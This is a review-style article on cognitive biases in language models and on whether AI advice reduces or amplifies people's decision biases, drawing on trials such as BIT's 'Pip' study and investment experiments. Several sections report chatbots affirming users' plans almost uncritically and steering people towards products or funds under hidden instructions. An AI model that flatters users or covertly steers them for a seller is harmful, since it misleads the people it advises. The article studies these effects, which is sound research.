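The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their average bias score, ignoring direction, was 0.031 higher (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). The size of the bias did not reliably fall in any model as it reasoned for longer.

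The second result covers only a narrow range of reasoning lengths, because the models did not use all the reasoning they were allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an average of 437 tokens under the lowest limit above zero and only 620 under the highest. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens whatever the limit, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the limits and wrote about 1,100 to 1,600 tokens. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that reason for many pages.

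The direction of the biases was more surprising.

| Bias | Average score | Reliable across the five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | No |
| Availability | −0.04 | No |

Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in people, and all seven models showed it. Framing had the opposite effect, so wording that makes people favour an option made the models less likely to choose it. Loss aversion (weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain), confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing plan because of an earlier decision) also leaned the opposite way in every model. Each of these three was tested with only five scenarios, so the results could reflect the choice of scenarios.

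Kraishan suggests that models trained to give rational-sounding answers may have overcorrected. This would make a checklist of human biases a poor way to audit them. An auditor who tested only for the human framing effect would not find it, and could miss that the wording still changes the model's answer.

The largest reversal may not be a bias. Kraishan notes that on the loss-aversion scenarios, a chooser who maximised expected value would also get a negative score. By that standard the models may have chosen well, and the score's distance from zero does not measure irrationality. On the scores that ignore direction, even an unbiased model would usually score above zero, because ten random answers to each version will rarely have exactly the same average.

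The reversed framing effect also differs from the human-like preferences that Bini and colleagues found in older models. Changes in training between the generations may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different questions, which could explain it just as well.

### Familiar problems and edited versions

The Linda problem and its solution appear in many books and web pages. If a model saw them in training, a problem computer scientists call test contamination, it may repeat the solution without being able to apply the rule to a new case.

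*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this weakness in Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe. Jev reads a situation and a list of options, and returns a choice with a probability for each option instead of a chatbot's conversational reply, so other software can use its output directly. The researchers collected 41,500 responses in the autumn of 2026, 16,500 of them on classic problems and adapted versions of those problems. The other 25,000 tested whether a car buyer's ethnicity or gender changed the price Jev recommended, and the effect was very small.

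The original conjunction problem and an edited version both ask whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly in 500 of 500 responses, but the edited version in 0 of 500. Its average confidence in the wrong answer was about 95%, on a scale where 0 is an even split.

This dramatic contrast is between only two questions, and asking a model the same question 500 times shows only how stable its answer is. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev broke the rule in 54% of these responses. It was always right on 11 scenarios and always wrong on nine. For two scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed its answers from always wrong to always right.

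So Jev applies the rule in some new cases and not in others, which would not be visible from a single question. A researcher who picked one of the 30 scenarios at random would have had a 37% chance of concluding that Jev never commits the fallacy and a 30% chance of concluding that it always does. Imperatrice and colleagues do not claim that Jev memorised the original problem, since the edited version may be harder for some other reason. Whether or not it did, a perfect score on a famous problem is weak evidence about how a model will judge a user's own problem, which is unlikely to be in any textbook.

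Other models may do better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke the conjunction rule, compared with 58.5% of people's.

Jev's probabilities showed biases that did not appear in its choices. The table shows how Jev responded when a problem described outcomes as losses instead of gains, or mentioned money already spent. In the sunk-cost problem, the project is a bad investment whether or not money has already gone into it.

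| Problem | Effect on choices | Effect on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, original | Certain option fell from 100% to 97% | Risky option rose by 34 points |
| Framing, edited | None | Risky option fell by 11 points |
| Sunk cost, original | None | Investing rose by 5 to 6 points |
| Sunk cost, edited | None | Investing rose by 9 points |

These shifts matter when software acts on the probability, but not to a person who reads only the recommendation. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model is at least 80% sure. An irrelevant detail that lowers the probability from 83% to 77% sends the request to a human, although the model still recommends the same option. The framing results also change direction between the original and edited problems, so a correction based on one set could make the bias worse on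 the other.

Jev showed anchoring too, though much less than people do. It recommended a sentence for shoplifting after reading the sum of two dice. Its average sentence was 0.3 months longer when the sum was 9 than when it was 3. In the experiment on legal professionals that inspired the test, the same two numbers produced a difference of about 2.5 months.

Familiarity with the research can also push a model towards a bias. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 read the abstracts of three reviews of loss aversion before deciding whether to accept a series of bets. The reviews estimated that people weigh a loss 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as an equal gain. The more loss aversion a review reported, the more the models showed in their own choices, even when the text described loss aversion as a bias. The models were told to answer using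 only the information provided, so their choices may reflect that instruction more than a preference. Still, a model that has read about a classic experiment has usually read both the correct answer and what most people chose, and it could reproduce either.

### Tests of newer models

Most of the models in these studies are at least a year old. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026) covers several newer ones that can search for information. On its "confirm" measure of confirmation bias, the effect was 42.0 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna. It was between 21 and 34 points for three Chinese models, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-Next. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, it was −1 or −2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

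Some newer models show confirmation bias and others do not. This seems to depend more on the developer than on the release date. Results for a single model also vary by test. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 had an effect of 15.2 points on the "confirm" measure but no more than 1 point on two others in the same table. In Kraishan's scenarios, the same model's confirmation bias ran in the opposite direction to that of humans.

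Anchoring has persisted most among the classic biases, but the findings on it conflict. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* summarises two 2025 studies, one of them on price negotiations, that found less anchoring in reasoning models. It also cites a 2026 study by Lou and Sun in which anchoring remained in stronger GPT models, even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

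A general bias score is therefore of little use to someone choosing a model as an adviser. A company would learn more by giving the model 30 past company decisions, each with and without an irrelevant number, and comparing the answers.

### Debiasing a model by prompt

Bini and colleagues found that a short instruction made models only slightly more rational. They told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the standard economic theory of consistent choice under risk. Rational answers rose by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. Telling models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered rational answers to preference questions by about 4 points.

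Adding more guidance to the prompt did not improve the answers further. On three questions about risky choices, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no clear benefit. Adding a summary of the human errors and an instruction to avoid them reduced rational answers by about 29 points and increased human-like ones by about 20. This fits Yechiam and Tarabeih's finding that a description of a bias can act as an example to follow. It also suggests that users should be careful about pasting a list of biases into a prompt.

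Debiasing prompts work better for some biases than for others. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 on four families of bias. Without a debiasing prompt, the models chose the first option in a list of opinions 77% to 79% of the time, when chance would give 37%. With debiasing prompts, a score for ignoring the order of options rose by 40.5 points. Accuracy rose by 5.9 points on ambiguous questions about social groups, but fell by 4.4 points on judgment tasks such as anchoring and sunk costs. These changes seem to be measured against prompts that encouraged the bias, so the gains over an ordinary prompt may be smaller.

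The warnings may have failed on judgment tasks because they were written for human biases. These tasks came from the same collection that Kraishan used, where most biases ran opposite to the human ones. A model that leans away from the human error would move further from a neutral answer if it followed a warning against that error. People face a similar difficulty when a warning doesn't tell them which way to correct.

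Kraishan tried a narrower instruction, asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but the average drop was only 0.015 from a score of 0.163, or about 9%. The drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), and two of the seven models did not improve.

Developers can also reduce bias by changing a model's internal activity, which ordinary chatbot users cannot do. Huang and colleagues identified patterns of activity that accompany biased answers and subtracted them as the model ran. This cut biased answers by 26% to 32%. In Qwen, however, the correction for judgment biases lowered scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 points.

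Users can ask a model the same question in more than one way. If it recommends whichever option is listed first, or says "no" both to acting and to not acting, its advice depends on how the question is phrased. Software could run this check automatically, but the check would not reveal which answer is better or detect an error that appears in every version of the question.

### Which answers count as biased

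All these tests assume a standard that an unbiased model would meet. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that researchers often choose the wrong standard, drawing on a long dispute about whether people are as irrational as psychologists have claimed. A later version of the paper, *Cognitive bias in large language models*, sets out the argument in detail. Thorstad argues that to decide whether a model is biased, we should ask whether a person who gave the same answer in the same position would be violating a genuine standard of good judgment. He argues that in several published cases, that person would be judging reasonably.

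In a famous card puzzle, four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and you have to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Logically, you should turn over the ace and the seven, because only an ace without a two can break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people do so, and many choose the ace and the two. The language model Chinchilla also tended to turn over the two. But if the aim is to learn whether aces and twos tend to go together, and both are rare, the ace and the two are the most informative cards. On this view, people and models are answering a sensible question, though not the one the experimenter intended.

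In another case, researchers placed a plausible but wrong solution before a programming problem and found that code-writing models copied parts of it. The researchers described this as anchoring. The paper replies that code in a prompt is normally there because it is relevant, so a model has good reason to use it. The same reply applies to the house buyer in the earlier example. An asking price of £400,000 is evidence of what the house is worth, so moving an estimate towards it is a bias only if the estimate moves too far.

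The third case allows a numerical test of the argument. Lin and Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories, four for types of statement about an interaction and one for no interaction. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A". They reasoned that an unbiased model would now have to guess, choosing each category 20% of the time, and treated any departure from 20% as availability bias. But 85.2% of the examples in the full dataset were in the "no interaction" category. The paper argues that a model with no other information should use that fact, just as a doctor should consider how common a disease is.

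Adding the 20% back to Lin and Ng's bias scores gives the share of descriptions that the model put in the "no interaction" category.

| Training examples | Share classified as "no interaction" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46.3% |
| 100 | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 59.7% |
| 10,000 | 67.0% |
| 25,296 | 72.0% |

The argument succeeds against Lin and Ng's 20% standard, because a model that met it would be committing base-rate neglect and would do worse at the task. The paper adds that the model relied too little, if anything, on what it had learned. This is true of the last row, where 72.0% is below 85.2%.

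It does not hold for the model trained on 100 examples, whose share of 97.7% is above the base rate. That share might still be defensible, because someone who has to name one category with no other information will be right most often by always naming the most common one. By that standard, the later models, with shares of 60% to 72%, named it far too rarely. Unless the remaining words in the descriptions gave them some reason to choose other categories, no single standard makes all five rows look reasonable. Rejecting the charge of availability bias therefore does not show that the model judged well.

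The defence works best for belief tasks in which the supposedly irrelevant feature carries some information. It is much weaker when a model gives different answers to two equivalent versions of a question. The order of two options carries no information about which is better, and neither does the choice between "lives saved" and "lives lost". Thorstad accepts that the framing effect Talboy and Fuller found is real and undesirable. The bias towards "no" and Jev's response to the dice belong in the same category.

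Consistency is only part of good judgment. A model that always chose the certain option would show no framing effect, but it would choose badly when the gamble was far better. In the title of a 2026 paper, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi write that models "displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers".

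## Whether consulting a model reduces people's biases

To see whether a model's advice helps, researchers compare the size of a bias in people with and without it.

### Four biases with and without a chatbot

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that began inside the British government, ran a trial of this kind in August 2025. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (BIT, 2025) analyses the answers of 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, whom BIT had randomly assigned to four groups. One group had no model. The "click" group could open a chat with "Pip", a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the current question in its instructions. In the "shown" group, Pip's advice was harder to avoid. The "reflective" group had the same access, but BIT instructed Pip to ask questions instead of giving answers.

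Four of the scenarios tested for a bias, and each came in two versions that BIT assigned at random:

- **Anchoring.** People said whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated it.
- **Sunk costs.** A club organiser has booked a hotel room for a meeting when a library offers a better room free. The organiser has either paid the full $300, which is not refundable, or paid a $30 deposit and still owes $270.
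- **Outcome bias**, or judging a decision by its result. A taxi driver chooses a route on which 11% of drivers reach the airport late over one on which 15% do. The passenger either catches the flight or misses it. People then choose a route for the next trip.
- **The decoy effect.** A magazine costs $59 online, or $125 online and in print. Half the people also saw a decoy, print alone for $125.

The table shows how much the answers differed between the two versions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without a model.

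| Bias | No model | Click | Shown | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: shift in the median estimate | 24,000 | 10,000* | 2,000* | 20,000 |
| Sunk costs: extra share keeping the hotel | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points* | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: extra share choosing the worse route | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points* | 25 points |
| Decoy effect: fall in the share choosing the cheapest option | 10 points | 18 points* | 30 points* | 17 points |

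The same chatbot, used in the same way, reduced three biases and amplified a fourth. If Pip gave the same advice whichever version people saw, the formula for advice gives the weight people placed on it. A fall from 29 to 16 points implies a weight of about 0.45, and a fall from 32 to 10 implies about 0.7. Both weights are above the average of 0.39 in the earlier research on advice.

The anchoring result comes mostly from a fact that Pip could supply. About 9,900 babies are born in the United States each day. Among people who saw the low anchor, the median estimate was about 600 without a model and about 8,800 in the shown group. Most people in the shown group seem to have adopted a figure close to the truth, so the anchor had little effect on their estimates. Questions can't supply a fact, and the reflective group's median after the low anchor was only about 300.

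The sunk-cost result is harder to interpret because the two versions also differ in how much money moving would save. Someone who has paid only the deposit saves $270 by moving to the library, while someone who has paid in full saves nothing. A person with another reason to keep the hotel, such as having already told the members, could sensibly move after paying the deposit but stay after paying in full. The 29-point gap therefore probably overstates the sunk-cost effect. Pip's advice to move was still sound, because the library is the better choice in both versions as BIT wrote them.

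### How the model made the decoy effect worse

BIT does not know exactly why the decoy effect grew, but its own trial conversations with Pip suggest an explanation. When people saw only two subscriptions, Pip could make the more expensive one seem like a trick by describing it as an "anchor" meant to make the cheaper one look good. BIT considers this a misuse of the idea. When the decoy was present, Pip correctly identified it and explained that it pushes people towards the more expensive subscription. But Pip then called that subscription "the most logical choice" because it was plainly better than the decoy, which is the same comparison that makes a decoy work.

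The advice therefore pushed people in opposite directions depending on whether the choices included a decoy, which should not have mattered. BIT's estimates imply that Pip raised the share choosing the cheapest subscription from about 78% to 85% without the decoy and lowered it from about 68% to 55% with it. If people gave the advice a weight of 0.5, Pip's recommendations must have shifted by about 50 percentage points between the two versions, five times as much as the choices of people without a model.

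The result also shows that a model can name a bias correctly and still give biased advice. Users may trust a recommendation more if they have just read an accurate explanation of decoys.

When people answered without a model's help, adding the decoy did not lead more of them to choose the more expensive combined subscription, unlike in earlier studies. The 10 points that the cheapest option lost must have gone to the decoy, which some people may have chosen because they wanted only the print edition or read the options carelessly.

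The choice of subscription is also a preference task, because the best option depends on the buyer. In all three scenarios where Pip helped, one answer was correct or clearly better. This fits the finding that large models reason well about beliefs but have human-like preferences, though one scenario per bias is too few to confirm the pattern.

### How far dropout weakens the trial

BIT writes in its summary that people in the shown group saw Pip's advice by default, but in its methods section that they had to send Pip at least one message before they could answer each question. The second description fits the rest of the report better. The shown group took a median of almost 10 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for people without a model, and BIT blames the dropout on making people use the AI. If the methods section is right, the trial's strongest results come from people who had to consult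 the model.

The click group is closer to everyday use, since people could ignore Pip. Anchoring fell by more than half in that group, but the other two biases fell by about 6 or 7 points, which could be due to chance.

Of the people who started, 94% finished in the group without a model, 83% in the click group, 70% in the shown group and 65% in the reflective group. Random assignment makes groups comparable only at the start, and those who finished were younger than those who left and more likely to have an above-average income. The share who had used a language model before also differed between groups, from 42% in the group without a model to 50% in the reflective group.

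By a rough calculation, this difference in dropout could hide or reverse a 13-point reduction in the sunk-cost effect. To match the shown group's dropout, we would have to remove about 26 of every 100 people who finished without a model. In the version where the organiser had paid in full, about 52 of those 100 kept the hotel. After the removal, the share keeping the hotel would fall from 52% to 35% if all 26 people removed had kept it, or rise to 70% if none had.

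BIT did this calculation more carefully and found that, in the worst case, some of the results could shrink substantially or reverse. The worst case is unlikely because it would require everyone who left to lean the same way. The falls in anchoring and outcome bias are large enough that they are probably real, but their exact sizes are uncertain, and the sunk-cost result is less secure.

### Consistency in moral dilemmas

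The reflective version had its clearest effect on a pair of trolley problems. In one, Denise can switch a train to a side track, killing one person instead of five. In the other, Frank can save five people by shoving a man off a bridge into the train's path. People usually approve of switching the train and condemn the shove. The gap between the two was significantly smaller in the reflective group, at about 56 points rather than 71. BIT suggests that Pip's questions led people to notice the similarity between the cases.

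That explanation may not fit the data. BIT's regression table seems to compare people according to which dilemma they saw first. If so, they gave these answers before seeing the other dilemma, so they could not compare the two. The estimates imply that the gap closed because approval of the shove rose from about 14% to 27%, while approval of switching the train hardly changed.

It is also unclear whether a smaller gap is an improvement. BIT points out that someone who follows Kant's ethics has a reason to judge the cases differently, since Frank would be using the man as a means to an end. The cases describe two different acts rather than two wordings of the same act, so an unbiased person need not judge them alike.

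### Carryover

After the main scenarios, BIT removed Pip and gave everyone two new problems. One offered gym memberships with or without a decoy. In the other, people said how likely they were to see a film with terrible reviews when they either had a ticket they couldn't return or would have to buy one. Neither bias differed significantly between the groups, so neither the help with sunk costs nor the harm from the decoy advice visibly carried over.

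The film problem was a poor test of carryover. Someone with a ticket can go for free, while someone without one has to pay £15 or $20. A person who would enjoy the film slightly should go only if they already have a ticket, so even an unbiased group would show a gap between the two cases.

The result also doesn't contradict Vicente and Matute, whose participants kept making an AI's errors after its recommendations stopped. Those participants had seen recommendations on many similar images, whereas BIT's participants had consulted Pip about each bias once and then had to recognise it in a new story. Lasting benefits may also need practice, as in the training games. A single piece of good advice probably does little beyond solving the user's immediate problem.

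### Answers and questions

A second experiment supports BIT's finding that a model's questions may help less than its answers. In *GenAI Improves Decision-Making* (Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues, 2025), 434 people made decisions before and after one exchange with ChatGPT. With ordinary instructions, ChatGPT significantly reduced the effect of bias in every scenario. Instructions meant to make people reflect did not increase the benefit. The study compared people's earlier and later decisions, so some of the improvement could come from thinking about the same problem twice.

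Both results are some evidence against the view that a model helps most when it asks questions. However, questions are unlikely to help more than a good answer when the problem is short and the model can solve it. They should help more when the model is wrong, and BIT's trial provides weak evidence of this. Where Pip's advice was bad, the decoy effect grew by about 7 points in the reflective group and about 20 in the shown group.

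In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave measured how much the effect of consulting a chatbot depends on whether its answer is right. In three experiments, 1,372 people took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one.

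According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), when the chatbot was right, people who consulted it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it, and when it was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate. At those rates, consulting it improves average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5% of the time, a threshold current models would easily pass on such puzzles. The people who chose to consult it may have differed from the rest, so the size of the gain is less certain than the difference between the effects of right and wrong advice.

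Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". It can remove a person's error without improving their reasoning. Someone who would have answered "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem but copies the AI's "5 cents" gets it right, but they would also have copied a wrong answer.

### From an isolated model to a conversation

Pip's advice depended on an irrelevant option in the question. Advice can also depend on what the user says, so it is hard to predict from tests of the model alone. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, a paper by Maximilian Maier and colleagues, gives an example.

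The researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision, so the choice involved real money. Some people decided alone, some after a live chat with another participant, and some after a chat with ChatGPT-5.5. Before getting advice, people in the two chat groups stated how much they were thinking of giving. The final sample of 572 included the participants who served as advisers.

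| Advice | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |
| From a person | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| From the model | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the evidence for no effect is fairly weak. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1 when people consulted the model rather than getting no advice.

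When asked alone, the model always gave away the full £97, even in the role of an adviser. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as human advisers' £35.90. The researchers explain that human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same population, while the model came to resemble its users by accommodating their views.

The conversations support this. The model affirmed the user's plan in 87% of them, either openly or by building its advice on the plan, compared with 47% for human advisers. The model never openly challenged a plan, and human advisers did so only 3% of the time. People nevertheless rated the model as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, perhaps partly because it wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for a human adviser.

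A prediction based on the isolated model would have been badly wrong. Someone who would donate £30.40 without advice, and who gives advice the average weight of 0.39, should donate about £56 after hearing "£97" but only £33 after hearing "£36.70". This difference in advice accounts for most of the error, though people may also have given the advice less weight than usual. The £36.70 figure is also limited because the model named an amount in only 64% of conversations.

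Testing a model without a user's opinion may overstate a fixed bias that the opinion would weaken, or miss a bias that the model adopts only when the user expresses it. For example, a model that diagnoses well alone can do worse after reading a doctor's mistaken opinion. A useful bias test would therefore include a user's stated view and vary it.

Accommodating the user is sometimes reasonable, as when a person mentions unpaid bills and the model suggests a smaller donation. The experiment cannot show whether the model reduces bias, because there is no correct amount to give and the researchers did not vary an irrelevant feature that an unbiased donor would ignore. If the model had raised donations by £20, that would have shown only that it influenced people, not that it made them less biased. A test of debiasing could describe the choice to one group as keeping money and to another as giving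 it away, then check whether a conversation with the model narrowed the difference between the groups' donations.

The measured effect of AI advice also depends on how researchers present it. *Experimenting with GenAI*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compared screenshots of AI advice with live chats and found that screenshots can exaggerate its effect. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, the gap between the effects of approving and disapproving replies was about twice as large when people read a single reply about an imagined dispute as when they chatted live about a real one, though the type of dispute may explain some of that difference.

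The INSEAD paper also tested hidden instructions that told the assistant to counter a bias during the conversation. These instructions shifted well-established decision biases by large amounts, but the assistant's success depended on how people used it, which varied widely. A company could therefore build debiasing into a chatbot without asking users to learn a method, but it could just as easily hide instructions that serve its own interests.

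### Financial advice that prevents mistakes

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested both uses in the same experiment. Investors decided how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3%.

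The choice has a correct answer, which depends on the amount invested. For someone investing 45 units, the fund with the lower purchase fee leaves the investor with (45 − 2) × 0.91, or 39.1 units before any growth, and the other leaves (45 − 6) × 0.97, or 37.8. For someone investing 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so the fund with the higher purchase fee is better. Growth multiplies both amounts equally, so the better fund stays better whatever the market does.

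Some investors received no advice, while others had to consult either a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or another participant. The researchers randomly chose which fund each chatbot should promote, and paid human advisers a commission if the investor chose the fund assigned to the adviser. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so after receiving advice.

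| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% |

When the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund, it removed almost two-thirds of the mistakes. No group used a chatbot that was free to recommend either fund. But when the researchers asked the same model to identify the better one, it was right 99% of the time, so such a chatbot would probably have helped about as much.

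The experiment shows that investors made fewer mistakes, but not that a particular bias was reduced. They may have chosen badly because one fee caught their attention or because they couldn't do the arithmetic, and advice to pick a particular fund corrects the choice in either case. The cause makes no difference to the investor's savings, but it does affect whether they will choose better next time without help, which the experiment did not test.

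Many people might also manage their money better if they followed a model's general financial advice. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They sent these to GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of people who followed its replies. More than 99% of the simulated people invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and almost all of those over 30 had substantial savings. Following the advice would have moved most of those surveyed closer to what economic theory recommends.

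The advice was weaker on finer points. It told people to cut their spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings to draw on. The advice given in response to men's requests would also lead to about 5% more wealth at retirement than the advice given in response to women's, because the model recommended fewer shares to women. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended shares came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest appeared when the researchers changed only the stated gender, which is a bias in the advice itself. Nobody in the study followed the advice, so the study shows what GPT-5.2 recommends, not how people would change.

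### Advice that steers

In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot lowered the share of correct choices by 29 percentage points when it promoted the worse fund and raised it by 24 when it promoted the better one. It would therefore have to promote the better fund more than about 55% of the time to help on average, and a person consulting it couldn't easily tell whether it met that threshold.

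Disclosing the conflict of interest did not protect investors. Those using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who represented the bank, might earn a bonus from their choice, yet they followed the chatbot just as often. The researchers did not tell them which choice would earn the bonus, though they could have guessed it from the recommendation. A clearer warning might not help much either. In a 2026 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, cited by Greubel and colleagues, chatbots led people to choose sponsored products more often, and labelling the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

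Human advisers who earned a commission also steered people, but less effectively. The chatbot's advantage over them was about 10 points when promoting the better fund and 14 when promoting the worse one. Persuasiveness therefore increases both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, and users can get the benefit without the harm only if they can tell good advice from bad.

Chatbots can also change what people buy even when they are not instructed to. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) randomly assigned shoppers in a laboratory to use a traditional search tool, GPT, Gemini or a GPT customised to push more expensive products. Shoppers spent more with each of the three chatbots than with the search tool, and the most with the customised GPT. Zac and Gal attribute this to subtle wording and more exposure to premium brands, not to a difference in how good people thought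 the products were.

A more expensive product may suit the buyer better, so spending more is not necessarily a mistake. The experiment shows a bias towards expensive products, the kind of fixed bias represented by c in the earlier formula. That bias could correct an error for a shopper who usually buys the cheapest item and regrets it. The customised version is more worrying, because its bias serves the seller regardless of what the shopper needs.

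### Named biases among investors

*The Double-Edged Mind*, by Damm, Bauer and colleagues, comes closer to testing a named bias. In the experiment, 374 people made investment decisions with real payoffs, using a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source. According to LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, they first chose between a standard share fund, a similar fund with environmental and social criteria, and cash, knowing only the name of each investment. They then reconsidered with the tool assigned to them. The chatbot was Gemini 2.0 Flash, though people did not know this.

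People with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it. They seemed to find investing easier and felt more confident. That could correct excessive caution, but it could also lead someone who will need the money next month to take a risk they shouldn't.

The researchers also gave people beliefs about the investments. People with the chatbot could confirm and strengthen these beliefs by asking it for supporting arguments. This amplified their confirmation bias, even though the chatbot had no bias of its own. The same chatbot might have reduced the bias if people had asked it for reasons against their choice, so the result depends on the user's questions as well as the model's design.

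An irrelevant part of the request can shift the recommendation too. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models pictures unrelated to the investment, then had them choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Pleasant pictures made models 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the risky asset but hardly changed their estimates of the probability that it was good, which stayed close to what Bayes' rule requires. An investor might therefore get less biased help by asking the model only for the probability and then choosing alone. This is a guess, because Zheng didn't test people.

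*Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?* (Aamodt et al., 2025) describes a registered trial that directly measures the disposition effect, the tendency to sell rising investments too early and hold falling ones too long. Researchers calculate it as the share of winning investments a person sells minus the share of losing ones, so someone who sells 40% of winners and 25% of losers scores 0.15.

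The researchers planned to recruit 294 investors, many of them day traders, and have them trade six invented assets over 14 rounds. A third would have no help, a third could ask ChatGPT anything, and a third would have ChatGPT with the rules and latest prices already entered. Comparing the last two groups would show how much of the benefit depends on users knowing what to ask. The trial may have little bias to remove, because the average bias score was already just below zero in the earlier data the researchers used to choose their sample size.

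## Whether models make the same errors as people

Whether a model can correct someone depends less on how biased the model is than on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a manager and a model each estimate how long ten projects will take. Each overestimates five projects by 20 days and underestimates the other five by 20 days, so neither is biased on average. The model is equally accurate whether it errs in the same direction as the manager on every project or in the opposite direction, but averaging their estimates leaves every error at 20 days in the first case and removes every error in the second.

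Error correlation measures this overlap. It is 1 when two judges' errors move together exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they move in exactly opposite directions. If two unbiased judges have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves this error when ρ is 0 but cuts it by only a tenth when ρ is 0.8.

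### When a model is guaranteed to help

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out how much overlap a person can tolerate without knowing exactly how good the model is. In their set-up, a person wants to estimate an unknown quantity θ, such as the size of an effect in a planned experiment, and has both their own estimate, φ_H, and the model's, φ_AI. Each estimate reflects the truth plus random error. All three quantities average zero, and the person's estimate is scaled to be the best forecast available without the model.

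The person can learn how closely the model's estimates match their own, but not how closely they match the truth. This is realistic for a scientist, who can ask a model about hundreds of possible experiments in a day but has to run them to find out whether the answers were right. The scientist assumes only that the model's estimates have a covariance of at least δ with the truth. (Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation.)

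The person then adds a fraction b of the model's estimate to their own. The mean squared error changes by:

b² · Var(φ_AI) − 2b · Cov(θ − φ_H, φ_AI)

The first term is the cost of adding the model's variation. The second is the benefit, which depends on whether the model's estimate follows θ − φ_H, the part of the truth that the person missed. Byun and Wilder split that covariance in two:

Cov(θ − φ_H, φ_AI) = Cov(θ, φ_AI) · Var(φ_H|θ) / Var(φ_H) − Cov(φ_H, φ_AI|θ)

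Var(φ_H|θ) is the variance of the person's error, so the fraction is the share of the variation in their estimates that is error. The last term is the covariance between the person's errors and the model's. Its largest possible value is γ. In the worst case, the model's covariance with the truth is only δ and the error covariance is γ. Some positive b is guaranteed to help if, and only if:

γ < δ · Var(φ_H|θ) / Var(φ_H)

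The best b then guarantees a reduction in mean squared error of:

(δ · Var(φ_H|θ) / Var(φ_H) − γ)² / Var(φ_AI)

Suppose Var(θ) = 1, Var(φ_H) = 0.5, Var(φ_H|θ) = 0.25, Var(φ_AI) = 1 and δ = 0.3. Half of the variation in the person's estimates is error, so the threshold for γ is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Without the model, the person's mean squared error is 0.5.

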